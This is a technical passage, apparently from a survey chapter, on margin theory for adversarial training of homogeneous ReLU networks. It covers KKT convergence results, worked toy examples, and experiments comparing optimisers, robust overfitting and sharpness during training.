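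The loss is also no longer convex in the parameters, because the network multiplies them together. The proofs for linear models used convexity to compare the weights with a reference path and to show that only one direction satisfies the KKT conditions.

Finally, dividing the score by the length of the weights no longer gives the distance to the boundary. If the output changes by at most $K$ per unit of Euclidean movement, an input with score $s$ is at least $s/K$ from the boundary. But $K$ depends on all the layers together, and the true distance can be much larger than $s/K$.

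### The theorem for clean training

The strongest general result is for homogeneous networks, which satisfy

$$f(s\theta; x) = s^k f(\theta; x) \quad \text{for all } s > 0.$$

ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, and their order $k$ is the number of layers. Rescaling the parameters multiplies every score by the same factor, so a fair comparison between networks uses the normalised margin

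$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^k}.$$

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study gradient flow on the exponential loss $L(\theta) = \sum_i e^{-y_i f(\theta; x_i)}$. Besides homogeneity and a mild regularity condition, they assume that the loss falls below 1 at some time. Every example then has a positive score, since a single mistake would cost at least 1. From that time on, the smoothed margin

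$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|_2^k}$$

never decreases. It is at most $\log n / \|\theta\|_2^k$ below the normalised margin, and this gap vanishes as the parameters grow. The normalised margin itself can dip for a short time.

The loss goes to zero like $1/(t (\log t)^{2 - 2/k})$, and the length of $\theta$ grows like $(\log t)^{1/k}$. With $k = 1$ these are the familiar rates for a linear classifier. Every limit point of $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$ lies along a KKT point of the problem

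$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

This problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. If we rescale $\theta$ until its smallest score is 1, its length becomes $\bar\gamma(\theta)^{-1/k}$, so the shortest feasible vector has the largest normalised margin.

The theorem is stated for limit points because the direction need not converge. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction keeps moving around a circle. Ji and Telgarsky later ruled this out for the usual network architectures.

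For the logistic loss and other losses with an exponential tail, the smoothed margin generalises to $\ell^{-1}(L(\theta))/\|\theta\|_2^k$, where $\ell^{-1}$ is the inverse of the loss function. Lyu and Li also cover gradient descent with small finite steps, but only for networks that are twice differentiable in their parameters, which excludes ReLU networks.

### A larger normalised margin can mean less robustness

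A small example shows how much weaker this result is than its linear counterpart. Suppose there are two examples, at $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$, both with label $+1$. Compare two networks with parameter vectors of length 1:

- The one-unit network computes $\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1)$ and gives both examples a score of 1.5.
- The two-unit network has one unit along each example, with $a_j = \|w_j\|_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Each unit is inactive on the other example, and both examples have a score of 1.25.

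The one-unit and two-unit networks are both KKT points after rescaling. The one-unit network has the largest normalised margin of any network of this form. But if training starts with one unit along each example, each unit receives a gradient only from its own example, so gradient flow always keeps the two-unit arrangement. The starting point therefore affects the limit, unlike in the linear case.

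The two-unit network is nevertheless more robust. Either example must move a Euclidean distance of 3 to bring the one-unit network's score to zero, and a distance of 5 for the two-unit network. Lyu and Li point out that the normalised margin is a lower bound on this distance in fully connected ReLU networks. For two layers the bound improves to twice the normalised margin, which gives 3 for the one-unit network, the exact distance, and 2.5 for the two-unit network, half the true distance.

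### The theorem for adversarial training

Lv and Zhu extended the KKT result to adversarial training with FGSM, PGD and the fast gradient method (FGM), an $\ell_2$ attack that takes one step along the gradient. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks*, state a version for networks that multiply tensors instead of matrices. In both cases the attack assigns each example a perturbation $\delta_i(\theta)$ that depends on the current parameters. The perturbed score is

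$$g_i(\theta) = y_i f\big(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i(\theta)\big),$$

and the training loss is the average of $\ell(g_i(\theta))$. The theorem in the form of Wang, Li and colleagues has these conditions:

- The network is homogeneous in its parameters.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential and logistic losses do.
- The perturbations are scale-invariant, meaning that $\delta_i(s\theta) = \delta_i(\theta)$ for every $s > 0$.
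- At some time, training gets the loss below a threshold at which every perturbed example has a positive score. For the exponential loss, the average has to fall to $1/n$.

Gradient flow on this loss then sends the loss to zero, and every limit point of $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$ lies along a KKT point of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f\big(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i(\theta)\big) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

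The training data do not have to be linearly separable. For a linear classifier with exact perturbations, this problem is the robust support vector machine, whose only KKT point lies along $u_{2,q}(c)$.

In the two-example data set, exact $\ell_2$ perturbations change which of the two networks has the larger normalised margin on the perturbed points. That margin is $(3 - c)/2$ for the one-unit network when $c \le 3$, and $(5 - c)/4$ for the two-unit network when $c \le 5$.

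| Radius $c$ | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

Above a radius of 1, the two-unit network has a better objective value in the adversarial problem than the one-unit network, and at a radius of 3 or more the one-unit network no longer meets the constraints. But between 1 and 3 both are still KKT points, and gradient flow that starts with every unit along $(1, 0)$ keeps them in that direction. Adversarial training can therefore end at the less robust network even when the other has a better objective value.

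### Why rescaling the parameters does not change the attack

Since $f(s\theta; x) = s^k f(\theta; x)$ for every input, the slope with respect to the input scales in the same way:

$$\nabla_x f(s\theta; x) = s^k\, \nabla_x f(\theta; x).$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $\ell'(y f)\, y\, \nabla_x f$. Since $\ell'$ is negative, this is a positive multiple of $-y \nabla_x f$. Rescaling the parameters changes the multiple but not the direction, and the standard attacks use only the direction:

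- FGSM adds $-c\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f)$, and a positive factor does not change any sign.
- FGM adds $-c\, y\, \nabla_x f / \|\nabla_x f\|_2$, and the factor cancels.
- PGD repeats steps of one of these kinds, with a projection after each. If two runs with parameters $\theta$ and $s\theta$ start at the same point, they take the same first step. The projection does not involve the parameters, so the two runs also agree after it and, by induction, after every later step.

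For PGD, the starting point must not depend on the length of $\theta$. The theorem does not cover drawing a new random starting point at every training step, which is common in practice, because the perturbation is then no longer a function of the parameters.

The exact worst perturbation is also scale-invariant, because multiplying all scores by $s^k$ does not change where the score is lowest. An attack that takes a fixed multiple of the raw loss gradient is not scale-invariant, because on a correctly classified example this gradient shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow. The perturbation would therefore shrink toward zero during training, and the limit would be close to that of clean training.

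### Why the adversarial margin grows

If the perturbations are scale-invariant, then

$$g_i(s\theta) = y_i f\big(s\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i(\theta)\big) = s^k g_i(\theta).$$

The perturbed score is therefore homogeneous with the same order as the clean score, and Lyu and Li's proof can use $g_i$ in place of $y_i f(\theta; x_i)$. The adversarial normalised margin is $\min_i g_i(\theta)/\|\theta\|_2^k$, and its smoothed version is

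$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/L)}{\|\theta\|_2^k}, \qquad L = \sum_i e^{-g_i(\theta)}.$$

To see why this never decreases once $L$ is below 1, write $\dot\theta = -\nabla L$ for the velocity of the parameters. Differentiating the homogeneity condition with respect to $s$ gives Euler's identity, $\theta \cdot \nabla g_i = k g_i$. Hence

$$\theta \cdot \dot\theta = \sum_i e^{-g_i}\, \theta \cdot \nabla g_i = k \sum_i e^{-g_i} g_i\ \ge\ k\, L \log(1/L)\ >\ 0.$$

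The first inequality holds because each $e^{-g_i}$ is at most $L$, so each $g_i$ is at least $\log(1/L)$. The parameters therefore keep getting longer.

The loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|_2^2$, so $\log(1/L)$ grows at the relative rate

$$\frac{\|\dot\theta\|_2^2}{L \log(1/L)}\ \ge\ \frac{k\,\|\dot\theta\|_2^2}{\theta \cdot \dot\theta}.$$

We can split $\dot\theta$ into a part along $\theta$, which lengthens the parameters, and a part at right angles, which turns them. The lengthening part contributes exactly $k$ times the relative growth rate of $\|\theta\|_2$ to the right-hand side. This equals the relative growth rate of the denominator of $\tilde\gamma$, so the two cancel and only the turning part remains. With $\hat\theta = \theta/\|\theta\|_2$,

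$$\frac{d \log\tilde\gamma}{dt}\ \ge\ k \left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\right\|_2^2 \Big/\ \frac{d\log\|\theta\|_2}{dt}\ \ge\ 0.$$

Whenever the parameters turn, the smoothed adversarial margin increases.

The KKT conditions follow from the same inequality. The margin has an upper bound, so $\log\tilde\gamma$ can increase only by a finite amount, while $\log\|\theta\|_2$ grows without limit. There must therefore be arbitrarily late times at which the direction of $\theta$ changes slowly relative to the growth of $\log\|\theta\|_2$. At these times $\dot\theta$ points almost along $\theta$, so $\theta$ is nearly a positive combination of the gradients $\nabla g_i$. The examples with the smallest perturbed scores dominate this combination because of the factors $e^{-g_i}$. These two properties are approximately the KKT conditions, and Lyu and Li use a limiting argument to show that the conditions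 hold exactly at every limit point.

### Exact and approximate attacks

If the attack finds the exact worst perturbation, the adversarial theorem follows almost directly from the clean one. The worst-case score is a minimum over a fixed set of perturbations, so it changes continuously with the parameters. The usual training step holds the perturbation fixed when computing the gradient, and under the smoothness conditions of Danskin's theorem, this is also the gradient of the worst-case loss.

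With approximate attacks, neither property is guaranteed. Wang, Li and colleagues define gradient flow for a loss that is locally Lipschitz, which rules out jumps. In a ReLU network, FGSM can cause jumps by abruptly switching the direction of an attack. Change the earlier network to

$$f(x) = 5|x_1| + b\max(0, x_2) + \max(0, -x_2)$$

and keep the example at $(1, 1)$ and the radius of 2. If $b$ is slightly negative, FGSM moves the example to $(-1, 3)$, where the score is about 5. If $b$ is slightly positive, FGSM moves it to $(-1, -1)$, where the score is 6. The FGSM score therefore jumps by 1 as $b$ crosses zero. If training pushes $b$ down through zero, the loss jumps up and the adversarial margin falls.

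When the perturbation changes smoothly with the parameters, as it can with FGM on a smooth network, the full gradient of $g_i$ includes a term for the effect of the parameters on the perturbation. The usual training step omits this term. The term is zero for exact perturbations but can be nonzero for approximate ones, in which case the algorithm does not follow the gradient flow in the theorem.

An approximate attack also defines a weaker margin. The score under the attack is never below the worst-case score, so a network can meet every constraint of the margin problem and still misclassify permitted perturbations. For example, the network $5|x_1| - \max(0, x_2)$ has an FGSM score of 2 at $(1, 1)$. If all its parameters are multiplied by $s$, the FGSM loss $e^{-2s^2}$ goes to zero as $s$ grows, while the true worst-case loss $e^{3s^2}$ goes to infinity. Mądry and colleagues found the same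 mismatch in practice, where networks they trained only on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

### Reaching the threshold

The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that training reaches the loss threshold. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because adversarially trained models can typically fit the perturbed training set. Whether a model does so depends on the radius and the network. The deep network that Yin and colleagues describe still misclassified some of its perturbed training images, so it had not reached the threshold.

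For linear classifiers, convexity and robust separability guarantee that gradient descent with suitable steps drives the worst-case loss to zero. A nonlinear network may get stuck before it classifies every perturbed point correctly, even if some choice of weights would do so. In the two-example data set with $c = 4$, for instance, the two-unit arrangement classifies every perturbed point correctly. But if every unit starts along $(1, 0)$ with a positive output weight, the adversary can make all the units inactive, and a standard training step then leaves them unchanged.

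Even after the threshold, a KKT point may be a poor solution. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, cite a proof that KKT points of the Euclidean margin problem may not even be locally optimal. The diagonal linear network that starts with one feature's parameters at zero ends at such a point, because moving a little weight to the unused feature would lower the norm.

### Biases and normalisation layers

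Biases in the first layer of a ReLU network do not break homogeneity, because multiplying all parameters by $s$ also multiplies $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ by $s$. A bias in the second layer does break it. The first layer's output and the second layer's weights each grow by a factor of $s$, so their product grows by $s^2$, while the bias grows only by $s$. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, causes the same kind of mismatch.

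In such networks the relative sizes of the terms change as the parameters grow, so the attack may also change. For clean training, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues cite work by Kunin and colleagues (2023) that extends the margin theory to some networks with biases and skip connections.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights $v$ by a constant does not change the network's output. A network whose hidden layers are all normalised and whose last layer is an ordinary linear one can still satisfy the homogeneity condition with $k = 1$. But because rescaling $v$ has no effect, $v \cdot \nabla_v g_i = 0$ for every example. The KKT conditions require $v$ to be a combination of the gradients $\nabla_v g_i$, and taking the inner product with $v$ gives $\|v\|_2^2 = 0$. The network is undefined at $v = 0$,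 so the conditions cannot be met.

Gradient flow leaves the length of $v$ unchanged while the last layer grows, so $v$ becomes negligible in $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$. The limit direction then contains no information about what the normalised layers have learned. In practice, normalisation layers usually also have adjustable biases and a small constant that prevents division by zero, and these break homogeneity.

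### Clean training can converge to non-robust networks

For linear classifiers, gradient descent on the clean loss converges to the classifier most robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations of the training points. In contrast, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study settings where two-layer ReLU networks can classify the training data both correctly and robustly. They prove that every KKT point of the clean margin problem in these settings is nonetheless vulnerable to small $\ell_2$ perturbations. Because the result covers every KKT point, a different initialization would not help.

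*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a related result for clustered data. Gradient flow on the clean loss produces two-layer ReLU networks that generalise well, even with far more parameters than examples. These networks are not robust, although the clusters are far enough apart for a robust boundary to exist.

A calculation with orthogonal examples shows how the margin can favour a non-robust network. Suppose there are 100 examples of length 100, all at right angles to each other, with 50 in each class. Examples from different classes are then about 141 apart. Without biases, the shortest parameter vector that gives every example a score of 1 uses one direction for each class,

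$$f(x) = \max(0,\, w_+ \cdot x) - \max(0,\, w_- \cdot x),$$

where $w_+$ is the sum of the positive examples divided by $100^2$, and $w_-$ is the same for the negative examples.

The adversary can attack all 50 examples of a class with the same perturbation. Subtracting $100\,w_+$ from a positive example and adding $100\,w_-$ lowers the first term from 1 to 0.5 and raises the second from 0 to 0.5, so the score becomes zero. This perturbation has length 10. In general, for $n$ orthogonal examples of length $R$, the required length is $R/\sqrt{n}$.

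A more robust network uses one unit per example and a bias that keeps the unit inactive until the input is close enough:

$$f(x) = \sum_i y_i \max\left(0,\ \frac{2\,x_i \cdot x}{R^2} - 1\right).$$

This network also gives every training example a score of 1. An adversary needs a perturbation of length $R/2$, or 50, to bring a score to zero, regardless of the number of examples. But the biases make the parameter norm large. With the parameters balanced between the layers, half the squared norm is about 100, compared with 0.14 for the network that merges the examples. Minimising the norm therefore strongly favours the less robust network.

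Adversarial training changes this comparison through its constraints. If the $\ell_2$ radius is 20 and the attack is exact, the merged network misclassifies perturbed training points, so it cannot solve the adversarial margin problem. The network with biases can meet the constraints after rescaling because it is homogeneous, with all its biases in the first layer. If adversarial training reaches the loss threshold, it must therefore find a network more robust than the merged one.

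Changing the activation function can also help, even with clean training. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) contrasts ReLU networks, for which clean training leads to non-robust solutions, with networks that use a polynomial version of ReLU, for which it leads to robust ones. The orthogonal examples suggest why. Suppose each unit computes

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|_2^{p-1}},$$

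where the denominator keeps the order of the two-layer network at 2. One unit that serves all $m$ examples of a class needs a norm cost proportional to $m^{p/2}$, while $m$ separate units together need a cost proportional to $m$. Merging is cheaper for ReLU, where $p = 1$, and separate units are cheaper when $p$ is above 2. With $p = 3$, the network of separate units has no biases and resists every perturbation shorter than about 71, half the distance between two examples. No classifier can do better on these data, so the bias towards a small norm now favours robustness.

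### Low-rank weights

Wang, Li and colleagues use the adversarial margin problem to study the structure of very deep and wide ReLU networks. They measure the rank of a weight matrix by its stable rank, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. The stable rank is close to 1 when one singular value dominates and reaches its maximum, the matrix's smaller dimension, when all of them are equal.

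The theorem assumes that some smaller network classifies every perturbed training point with a score of at least 1. In a much deeper network, a global minimiser of the adversarial margin problem then has weights whose typical stable rank, defined through a harmonic mean of the square roots across layers, is at most about the width of the smaller network's last hidden layer. For the tensor networks, the bound also grows with the number of data channels. In the limit of many layers, the bound does not depend on the larger network's own width.

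Low rank tightens their bound on the gap between adversarial training loss and adversarial test loss. A layer with $d_1 \times d_2$ weights contributes $d_1 d_2$ under a square root, whereas a layer of rank $r$ contributes $r(d_1 + d_2)$. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and rank 10, this reduces the contribution from 1,000,000 to 20,000 and its square root by a factor of about seven.

The two theorems do not quite establish the conclusion that gradient flow tends towards low-rank solutions, because the low-rank theorem describes a global minimiser, whereas the convergence theorem guarantees only a KKT point. In the special case of deep linear networks, the KKT conditions alone force the first matrix towards rank one.

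### Other optimisers and finite steps

For clean training, researchers have extended the homogeneous theory to other optimisers. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues prove that steepest descent with vanishing steps increases a margin measured in its own norm once the network fits the training data, and that its limit points are KKT points of the corresponding problem. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves KKT results for Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter, and Muon, which adjusts the singular values of each update matrix. These results require smooth networks. They do not carry over directly to adversarial training, because the worst-case score of a smooth network can still have kinks where the worst perturbation switches, as the term $c\|w\|_1$ shows for linear classifiers.

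Results for finite step sizes are also limited. According to Feng and Paudice, a 2025 sequel by Lv and Zhu still requires step sizes exponentially small in the dimension. Feng and Paudice's own theorem allows constant step sizes, but its proof depends on the convexity of the linear problem.

For nonlinear training, Feng and Paudice analyse a simple min-max model with large steps. They study its sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters when the adversarial examples are held fixed. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. In clean training of neural networks, the sharpness often rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near that value. In the min-max model, the sharpness converges to a value well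 below $2/\eta$. The model does not determine which margin a network reaches.

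## Nonlinear networks: what experiments show

Experiments on small image data sets only partly support the linear theory. Adversarial training can fit clean training images faster than clean training does, and the choice of optimiser can matter more once there are perturbations. But which optimiser gives the more robust network depends on the architecture, and the linear theory does not predict which one it will be.

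### What one can measure

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers every score by the same amount, $c\|w\|_p$, so we can compute the selected margin and compare it with the largest possible one. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that the drop is no longer the same for every input even in a model $w \cdot \phi(x)$ that is linear in its weights but first transforms the input. For example, if the score is $x^2$ and the radius is 1, the adversary can lower the score of the input 2 from 4 to 1, but that of the input 1 only from 1 to 0. For a general transformation, there is no formula for the drop.

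For homogeneous networks, the theorem of Lv and Zhu suggests tracking the adversarial normalised margin during training. A rising margin would support the theorem, but it would not show how close the network is to the largest possible margin, because that value is unknown.

It also would not show that the network is robust, as Vardi and colleagues' results for clean training illustrate. Lv and Zhu read their theorem as support for an old conjecture that adversarial training improves robustness by using adversarial examples to move the decision boundary. Testing that conjecture requires attacking the trained network. The experiments of Li and colleagues, Tsilivis and colleagues, and Feng and Paudice track loss, accuracy and curvature, which are less direct evidence about the theory.

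### Faster fitting of clean examples

With linear classifiers and $\ell_2$ perturbations, adversarial training lowers the clean loss faster than clean training does. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested whether this also happens in networks with one hidden layer. They trained the networks to tell 2s from 9s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent with 128 images per step. The attack was 20-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.8 or an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.8, the same as the $\ell_2$ radius.

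With either attack, adversarial training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy on the clean training images faster than clean training did. The advantage was clearest in the narrowest networks, listed as 64 × 64, and shrank as the width grew to 512 × 512. The results are curves, without an estimate of the speed-up.

Li and colleagues explain the effect of width by the margin at the hidden layer. They argue that a wider layer separates the two classes by more, so the same radius is further below the threshold and a larger radius would be needed. The formula for the clean loss of a linear classifier shows how strong such an effect could be. At $c = 0.95\gamma_2$ the loss falls roughly like $t^{-20}$, but if the margin doubles and $c$ stays the same, it falls only like about $t^{-1.9}$. The formula only loosely applies to a network, because the adversary perturbs the pixels rather than the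 hidden layer's outputs, and the hidden layer changes during training.

The rise in accuracy also goes beyond the linear result. In the linear case, much of the faster fall in loss comes from the weights growing longer, which does not change any prediction. The nonlinear networks' predictions improved sooner, but this happened while the networks were still misclassifying clean images. The formula describes training only after every perturbed point is classified correctly.

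Step size may explain part of the advantage. All the runs used the same step size of 0.00001, and perturbed images tend to produce larger gradients because their loss is higher. Clean training might have caught up with larger steps, as it does in linear models when the steps grow to compensate for the falling loss. Li and colleagues write that the acceleration in networks is not yet understood.

The strength of the $\ell_2$ attack is also uncertain. If the PGD step size of 0.01 was the Euclidean length of each step, 20 steps could move an image by at most 0.2, a fourteenth of the permitted radius. The curves show only clean training images, so we cannot determine from them whether the faster training produced more robust networks.

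### Gradient descent against sign descent

In linear models, the optimiser's step norm affects robust error on new data, and the effect is often larger with perturbations than without. Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in networks by comparing gradient descent with sign descent. They chose sign descent because it was the easiest alternative to train; coordinate descent changes only one weight at a time, which is impractical in a large model.

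The first networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, so they were homogeneous. Each run used 100 random MNIST images of the digits 2 and 7. The attack was PGD with ten steps of size 0.04 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2. In clean training, the two optimisers had similar test accuracy. In adversarial training, both reached 100% accuracy on perturbed training images, but sign descent was more accurate on perturbed test images, by 4.11 percentage points averaged over three random seeds.

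This supports the general claim that classifiers with equal robust training accuracy can differ on new data because different algorithms selected them, but not the linear rule for choosing the algorithm. For a linear classifier under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, that rule favours coordinate descent, and sign descent can do much worse than gradient descent. In a network, however, the step norm applies to the parameters of both layers, and a small parameter norm has no simple relation to distances between images. When Tsilivis and colleagues ran the experiment, no theorem described the limit of sign descent even in clean training of homogeneous networks. They call their expectation that the two optimisers would reach different kinds of solution "a leap of faith".

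The order reversed when they trained convolutional networks on all ten digits. Gradient descent now had the higher robust test accuracy, and its lead grew with fewer training images or a larger radius. Many other things changed as well:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 and 7 | all ten |
| Training images | 100 | several subset sizes |
| Biases | none | in the fully connected layers |
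| Starting weights | scaled down by a factor of 100 | PyTorch default |
| Loss | exponential | cross-entropy |
| Step size of gradient descent | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Step size of sign descent | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Higher robust test accuracy | sign descent | gradient descent |

The biases make the convolutional networks non-homogeneous, so the KKT theorem does not cover them. But the experiment cannot show that the biases, or any other single change, caused the reversal. Tsilivis and colleagues say a reversal is not very surprising, since even rewriting a linear classifier as a diagonal network changes which classifier gradient descent selects.

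It is also unclear how close the convolutional networks were to any limit. Training stopped when the loss first reached 0.001, or 0.1 in the harder settings, which also had the largest gaps. An average loss of 0.1 guarantees that every training example is classified correctly only if there are at most six examples. The networks may have classified their training images correctly anyway, but the theory describes the limit as the loss goes to zero, and 0.1 is far from zero. The gaps could therefore reflect the path each optimiser takes early in training.

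Both comparisons rest on three seeds, each with its own training images and starting weights. They also measure robustness with ten-step PGD, which can miss perturbations that would fool the network, so the reported robust accuracy is an upper limit. If PGD worked less well on networks trained by one of the optimisers, those networks would look more robust than they are.

### Robust overfitting

In the experiment with 2s and 7s, gradient descent showed robust overfitting late in training, but sign descent did not. In robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020, the error on perturbed test images falls and then rises again while the error on perturbed training images keeps falling.

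Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an implicit bias that takes effect late in training may cause robust overfitting or change its severity. In linear models, the weights keep turning towards the direction with the largest margin in the optimiser's norm long after the classifier gets every perturbed training point right. If a similar turn happens in a network and that margin suits the perturbations poorly, robustness on new images gets worse while accuracy on the perturbed training images stays at 100%. With a better-suited margin, the late phase would do no harm or would even help.

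Tsilivis and colleagues call this conjecture plausible and leave it for future work. Some evidence fits it. In Donhauser and colleagues' linear simulations, gradient descent had lower robust error when stopped early than when run to convergence. In a homogeneous network, scaling up the parameters cannot by itself raise the error, because it changes neither the predictions nor the worst perturbations. So when the test error rises, the direction of the parameters must have changed.

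That change need not be a move towards a larger margin. A network can also lose robustness by bending its boundary around a few unusual training images. To tell whether the adversarial normalised margin is linked to the test error, one would have to track both.

The comparison between the optimisers is also inconclusive, because they move at different speeds. Sign descent changes every weight by the full step size however small the gradient is, while the steps of gradient descent shrink as the loss falls. After the same number of steps, sign descent may be much closer to its limit than gradient descent is to its own. Sign descent could avoid overfitting because its limit is good, or because it passed quickly through the phase in which gradient descent overfits.

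### Curvature during training

In full-batch training of networks on clean data, the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) typically hovers near $2/\eta$, the stability limit for step size $\eta$. Cohen and colleagues described this in 2021 and called it the edge of stability.

In 2026, Feng and Paudice tested whether adversarial training does the same. They used full-batch gradient descent to train four networks, with between 293,000 and 854,000 parameters, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. The networks were a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network (which has skip connections) and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). The perturbations came from FGSM with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2/255 to 4/255, or from an $\ell_2$ attack with radii of 28/255 to 112/255.

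In clean training, the sharpness rose and then oscillated around $2/\eta$, except in the fully connected network at a step size of 0.005. In adversarial training, it also rose at first, but then oscillated while trending downward over longer periods. The adversarial loss fell almost steadily while the sharpness rose, then oscillated but kept falling overall once the sharpness began to drift down. The two stages also appeared when Feng and Paudice generated the perturbations with PGD, used 600 or 800 images, or trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

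One possible explanation is that the training data change at every step. To test this, Feng and Paudice gave the convolutional network small random perturbations at each step instead of adversarial ones. The sharpness then behaved as in clean training, so a changing loss is not enough by itself to produce the decline. But random perturbations change the loss much less than adversarial ones of the same size. For a linear score with Gaussian weights on the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, shifting each number up or down by $c$ at random typically changes the score by about a forty-fourth of the largest possible change. The experiment therefore leaves open whether larger changes in the loss would lower the sharpness even if they were not adversarial.

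Feng and Paudice's sharpness measurements also leave out some of the curvature, because they hold the perturbed images fixed. Tracking how the attack responds to the parameters would take too much computation. In a linear model, that response creates the kinks in the worst-case loss. On their linear data set with many tiny features, the curvature for fixed perturbations goes to zero along with the loss, but the occasional increases in the loss never stop. Falling sharpness in a network therefore does not mean that training has become stable, and the omitted response may be why the loss continues to oscillate.

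These results are weak evidence about which margin a network reaches. The networks were trained on squared loss because it shows the edge of stability most clearly, but the margin theorems require a loss with an exponential tail. Sharpness also doesn't measure robustness, since multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can change the sharpness without changing any prediction. The radii were also smaller than the usual 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and about 127/255 for $\ell_2$, so the pattern is untested at standard strengths.

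Feng and Paudice's min-max model suggests one possible mechanism for the decline. It has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and its loss is smallest when their product is zero. From a suitable starting point, clean gradient descent ends near $x = 0$ with a large $y$, where the sharpness is just below $2/\eta$. An adversary that can shift $x$ by up to $c$ raises the loss at such points, because a large $y$ magnifies the shift. Adversarial training therefore drives $y$ to zero and keeps $x$ small, and the sharpness ends at $(|x| + c)^2$, which is of order $\eta + c^2$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, $\eta + c^2$ is 0.02, while $2/\eta$ is 200. The model fits a single example, and Feng and Paudice leave open whether a general mechanism of this kind operates in real networks.
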